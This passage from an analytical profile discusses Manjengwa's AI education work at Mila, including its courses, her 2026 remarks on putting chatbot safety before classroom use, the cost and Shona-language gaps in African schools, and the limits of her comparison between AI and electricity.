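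An example with invented numbers shows why a researcher might need this. A model predicts which pupils will drop out of school. Of 1,000 pupils, 50 will leave, and the model flags 100, including 40 of those 50. That would look good in a paper, but the other 60 flagged pupils were never going to leave. Offering everyone on the list extra tutoring would waste a little money on those 60, but the model would do serious harm if a college got the list and rejected everyone on it. The researcher can't control every later use, but could, for instance, withhold any version that names individual pupils.

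Mila's *TRAIL* reports that 120 researchers have been certified since 2023, that 93 percent of participants would recommend the course, and that 74 percent said it significantly influenced their approach to research. The 74 percent figure is more interesting, but it is self-reported, and comparing participants' papers from before and after the course would provide better evidence. Mila also plans to release a free guide so that teachers elsewhere can run the course.

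A separate version of TRAIL is for professionals and leaders who work on AI projects. It runs live online, and participants can choose individual modules, according to Mila's *Trustworthy & Responsible Artificial Intelligence Learning*.

Mila runs the AI Policy Compass, a course for people who write or influence policy, with the Public Policy Forum, where Manjengwa has been a fellow. It covers the basics of AI, its current and emerging uses, and its risks and opportunities. Public Policy Forum's *AI Policy Compass for Policy Professionals* lists two-day sessions in Ottawa in November 2024 and March 2025, at $2,050 a person with 15 percent off for members. Mila scheduled a French-language session in Montreal for 1 and 2 September 2026. It is unclear whether the course predates Manjengwa's arrival at Mila, because she could have joined before or after the first of these sessions.

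With the same partner, Mila offers AI Advantage, a live online workshop in which public servants learn to use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in their daily work. Participants complete assignments and get personal feedback, according to Mila's *Our Programs*. Mila also builds courses for individual organisations and runs a five-day summer school on responsible AI and human rights. It planned to hold the school outside Canada for the first time in May 2026, in Mexico City, with the Mexican research centre CINVESTAV. IVADO (2025), a Montreal AI research consortium, joined as a partner.

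The courses on Udemy, a commercial online learning platform, came later, and Manjengwa's team most likely had a large part in them. Mila (2025) announced the partnership on 9 December 2025, with the first courses to follow from January. The announcement quotes the chief executives of both organisations and doesn't mention Manjengwa. The 82 million learners it cites are Udemy's whole audience, and very few of them will ever open a Mila course.

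Mila now offers two self-paced courses there, each of which takes one and a half to two hours. They use short videos, case studies and questions for reflection, and require no programming. "Foundations in Responsible AI & AI Ethics" teaches learners to spot ethical risks at each stage of an AI project. "Foundations in AI Enablement" covers how to get an organisation's staff to use AI well, with Mila's own experience as the case study. The use of case studies may be Manjengwa's influence, as she had taught with them since her first courses at Fireside Analytics, but many business courses use them too.

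The Udemy courses are probably new mainly in format. Mila describes their content as "already developed, tested, and delivered across sectors", so at least some of the material comes from earlier teaching. Two hours is a sixth of the time researchers spend on TRAIL, and learners can't get feedback from a video on what their risk assessments missed.

### Trust and advice to government

Outside Mila, Manjengwa belongs to the AI & Trust Working Group at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Trust is a practical problem for anyone who teaches AI, because people need to know when to check a language model's answers. Someone who always believes the model will eventually act on a hallucination, but never believing it makes it useless.

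According to WISE's biography, she has also advised on "AI policy and productivity initiatives for the Government of Canada", but it gives no department, date or document. Some of this advice may have been teaching, since the description fits the two courses that Mila runs with the Public Policy Forum, one on policy and one on productivity in the public service. Canada published a new national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, and Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed it. It is unknown whether Manjengwa contributed to the strategy.

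### Safety before teaching

At Mila's first conference on AI policy, on 15 January 2026, Manjengwa said that adults teach children not to stick their fingers in an electrical outlet. In the same way, she said, "we must ensure the safety of AI tools" before worrying about their use in education.

She had probably been thinking about chatbots and mental health. At an event leading up to the conference, she sat on a panel about safeguards with a family doctor, a professor of computational psychiatry and a clinical psychologist, among others. Mila was also preparing a hackathon with the telecoms company Bell and Kids Help Phone to protect children from harmful conversations with chatbots. Her order of priorities is right for a 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot at night, because how it responds to a child in crisis matters far more than how well it explains fractions.

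Her order of safety first and teaching later works less well for ordinary schoolwork. At the same conference, Namir Anani, who heads Canada's Information and Communications Technology Council, and André Côté of the policy institute The Dais warned that critical thinking is declining among young people, who tend to trust AI more than humans. If they are right, a chatbot that gives accurate and kind answers could still harm a pupil by doing all the homework. The harm would come from the educational use itself, so a school couldn't deal with safety without also dealing with teaching. Laurent Charlin, a Mila professor, saw both a chance of personalised education and a risk of manipulation. He called for robust systems rather than bans, because "the genie is out of the bottle".

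### Digital Learning Week

Manjengwa spoke to a larger audience that September at Digital Learning Week, UNESCO's annual meeting at its Paris headquarters. More than 1,000 people took part from 8 to 11 September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The programme covered what counts as a fact when software can produce text and images in seconds, the strain AI puts on teaching, and countries' control over their own technology. More than 25 education ministers, ten of them African, adopted a declaration on AI in the classroom.

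Manjengwa opened the week by asking whether AI would be "a boost or an electric shock" for education. Radio France Internationale interviewed her in French just before the week began. The resulting piece, allAfrica's *IA et apprentissages* (2026), is the fullest public account of her current views.

Just after the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, Manjengwa talked about dangers that are already here. She said models produce false statements that sound certain and reproduce the biases in their training data. For example, a model trained only on pictures of light-skinned people may draw a dark-skinned person badly. She was bluntest when talking about young people: "It is not your friend, it has no consciousness: it is mathematics."

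Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system is or could be conscious. Calling AI mathematics doesn't settle the question, because some of them think the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness. But Manjengwa's warning doesn't depend on whether chatbots are conscious. A chatbot can give a child bad advice either way, and a company with its own interests decides how it talks.

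### One teacher and 50 pupils

Her most concrete example of how African schools could use AI was to help teachers. She asked the interviewer to imagine a teacher with 50 pupils, some of whom still struggle with multiplication while others have moved on to powers. An AI tool could help the teacher prepare lessons, exams and exercises for each level.

Suppose the teacher asks for three worksheets. The first has questions like 6 × 4, the second 12 × 15, and the third 2⁵. The tool's answer key for the third gives 2⁵ = 10, a common mistake that comes from multiplying 2 by 5 instead of multiplying five 2s together to get 32. The teacher reads the key and corrects it before handing out the sheets. If the pupils had asked a chatbot on their own, any who got 10 would have had no reason to doubt it.

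This use fits her concern for safety, because an adult who knows the subject sees the output first. It also fits UNESCO's position, as allAfrica reported it, that AI should complement teachers' expertise and not replace it. But the gain is limited, because the teacher still has to work out which pupils need which sheet and mark 50 of them, unless the tool helps with that too.

Her second example is weaker. Her mother went to a rural school in Zimbabwe that had no laboratory. The pupils read that the liquid turns pink during a titration, which measures how concentrated a solution is by slowly adding another, and they passed the exam without ever seeing the colour. Manjengwa said AI-generated images could show it to such a class without replacing the teacher. A photograph or video of a real titration could also show it, and would be more reliable. The liquid should turn only very faintly pink;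 a strong pink means the student has added too much, and an image generator could easily get this wrong. AI would add more by answering the pupils' questions about what they had seen.

### Cost, power and Shona

Access to the most capable AI models can cost about $20 a month, and Manjengwa said this price becomes an obstacle if everyone is to have equally sophisticated models. At that price, subscriptions for a class of 50 would cost $1,000 a month, while one for the teacher would cost $20, which is another argument for starting with teachers. Schools can also use free versions, but then richer pupils get better answers.

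All these tools need electricity and an internet connection, which many African schools lack. Manjengwa was optimistic about this, saying Africa had made progress and could now plan for the long term based on the energy it has and the needs it expects.

The language problem may be harder to fix with money. Developers built the large models mainly in English, and they still handle many African languages poorly. The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls these languages "the blind spot of AI" on its cover. Manjengwa regularly tests ChatGPT and Claude in Shona. "They are improving, but they still make many, many mistakes," she said. This is one person's impression, but she is a native speaker who knows how the systems work.

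A model learns a language from examples, and the internet has far less Shona than English. In Shona, an adjective changes its beginning to match the noun, so a big boy is *mukomana mukuru* but a big chair is *chigaro chikuru*. A model with too few examples may mix up these forms or use Shona words in English sentence structures. The teacher with 50 pupils then has to correct more on each worksheet and saves less time.

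Training more African specialists would help bring local languages and school curricula into AI tools. Manjengwa cited research on African languages and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African AI specialists, as progress. More data would also help, but someone has to collect it from the people who speak and write the languages. When asked at the January conference about including Indigenous cultural data in AI models, Lynnsey Chartrand, who manages Indigenous initiatives at Mila, said that real inclusion means asking a community for permission and accepting a no. The same could apply to recordings of Shona stories.

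### How far the electricity comparison holds

In September Manjengwa expanded on her January remark about the outlet. She said that societies learned to distribute electricity and use it safely across different cultures, languages and countries, and that AI again requires them to govern, regulate and educate.

The comparison supports her main point that rules and public education work together. Fuses and wiring standards prevent most electrical accidents, and parents' warnings prevent many of the rest. Bare wires in a classroom would be unacceptable even if the children had taken a safety course, but no wiring standard can stop a determined child from pushing a fork into an outlet.

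The history of electricity supports her less on the order of events. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power station in New York in 1882, and the first national electrical code in the United States appeared 15 years later, in 1897. People learned some of its rules from fires and deaths. This is a reason to do better with AI, but electricity is not an example of a society making a technology safe before using it.

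AI also fails differently from electricity. Someone who touches a live wire knows it at once, but a pupil who learns that 2⁵ is 10 may not discover the mistake for years. An inspector who tests a socket can expect it to behave the same way next month. A safety test of a chatbot can go out of date quickly, because the chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a day and its developer may replace the model behind it. By Manjengwa's own account, chatbots also work less well for Shona speakers than for English speakers, while a socket works equally well for both.

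Most of these differences strengthen her case for education. Electricity is safe for people who don't understand it because engineers build nearly all the protection into the equipment. Nobody has yet built equivalent protection against false answers from AI, so users have to rely more on their own judgement.

### Access in 2023, training first in 2026

Manjengwa told Radio France Internationale that "we must first train young people" to use AI before putting it in their hands, allAfrica reported. In many places it's too late for that, because students already use it. In Kenya, they use generative AI to explain difficult ideas, prepare presentations and organise assignments, while schools and universities are still working out how to teach with it, according to allAfrica's *AI Is Already in Kenya's Classrooms. Is the Education System Ready?* (2026). A 2025 study of 137 educators at 13 Kenyan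 universities found that they saw significant potential in generative AI but worried about cheating, privacy, accuracy and over-reliance. Schools can still train pupils before giving them new tools, but training on the tools pupils already have on their phones has to happen alongside use.

Her advice also suits her employer, since Mila teaches people about AI and charges for some of its courses. But she believed in teaching people first long before she worked there, which is why she turned Fireside Analytics from consulting to courses.

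She sounded more eager in 2023. In Edugist's *Pockets of excellence of people are breaking barriers*, she told Boniface that learners must be exposed to AI "because this is what we use on the job", and said she used ChatGPT, code generators and image generators herself. To prepare African students for the future, she said, "they must have access to tools and techniques". She already used titration as an example of what AI could show a class. She also saw a large opportunity in administration, such as the paper forms a student needs to get into college, and wanted Africans to use AI to research the diseases that affect them. She said governments should start by choosing a priority, such as jobs or the climate, and then ask companies how they could help. The published excerpts do not mention safety.

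The two positions are compatible. In 2023 she was talking about what students need for work, and in 2026 about what should happen before young people get the tools. She still wants access, as her concern about the price of a subscription shows. She may also have had different ages in mind, since the 2023 interview dealt partly with college and careers, while the January remark was about children young enough to poke at electrical outlets. In 2023 she also worked for a start-up that sold AI products, but by 2026 she was at a research institute and had sat on a panel about what chatbots can do to young people's mental health.

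They could still conflict in practice, depending on how long the training takes. If pupils need a few lessons on hallucinations and bias, a school can teach those and give pupils the tools in the same term. But if a ministry decides to retrain every teacher in the country first, pupils who start secondary school this year could finish it without the access she called for in 2023.
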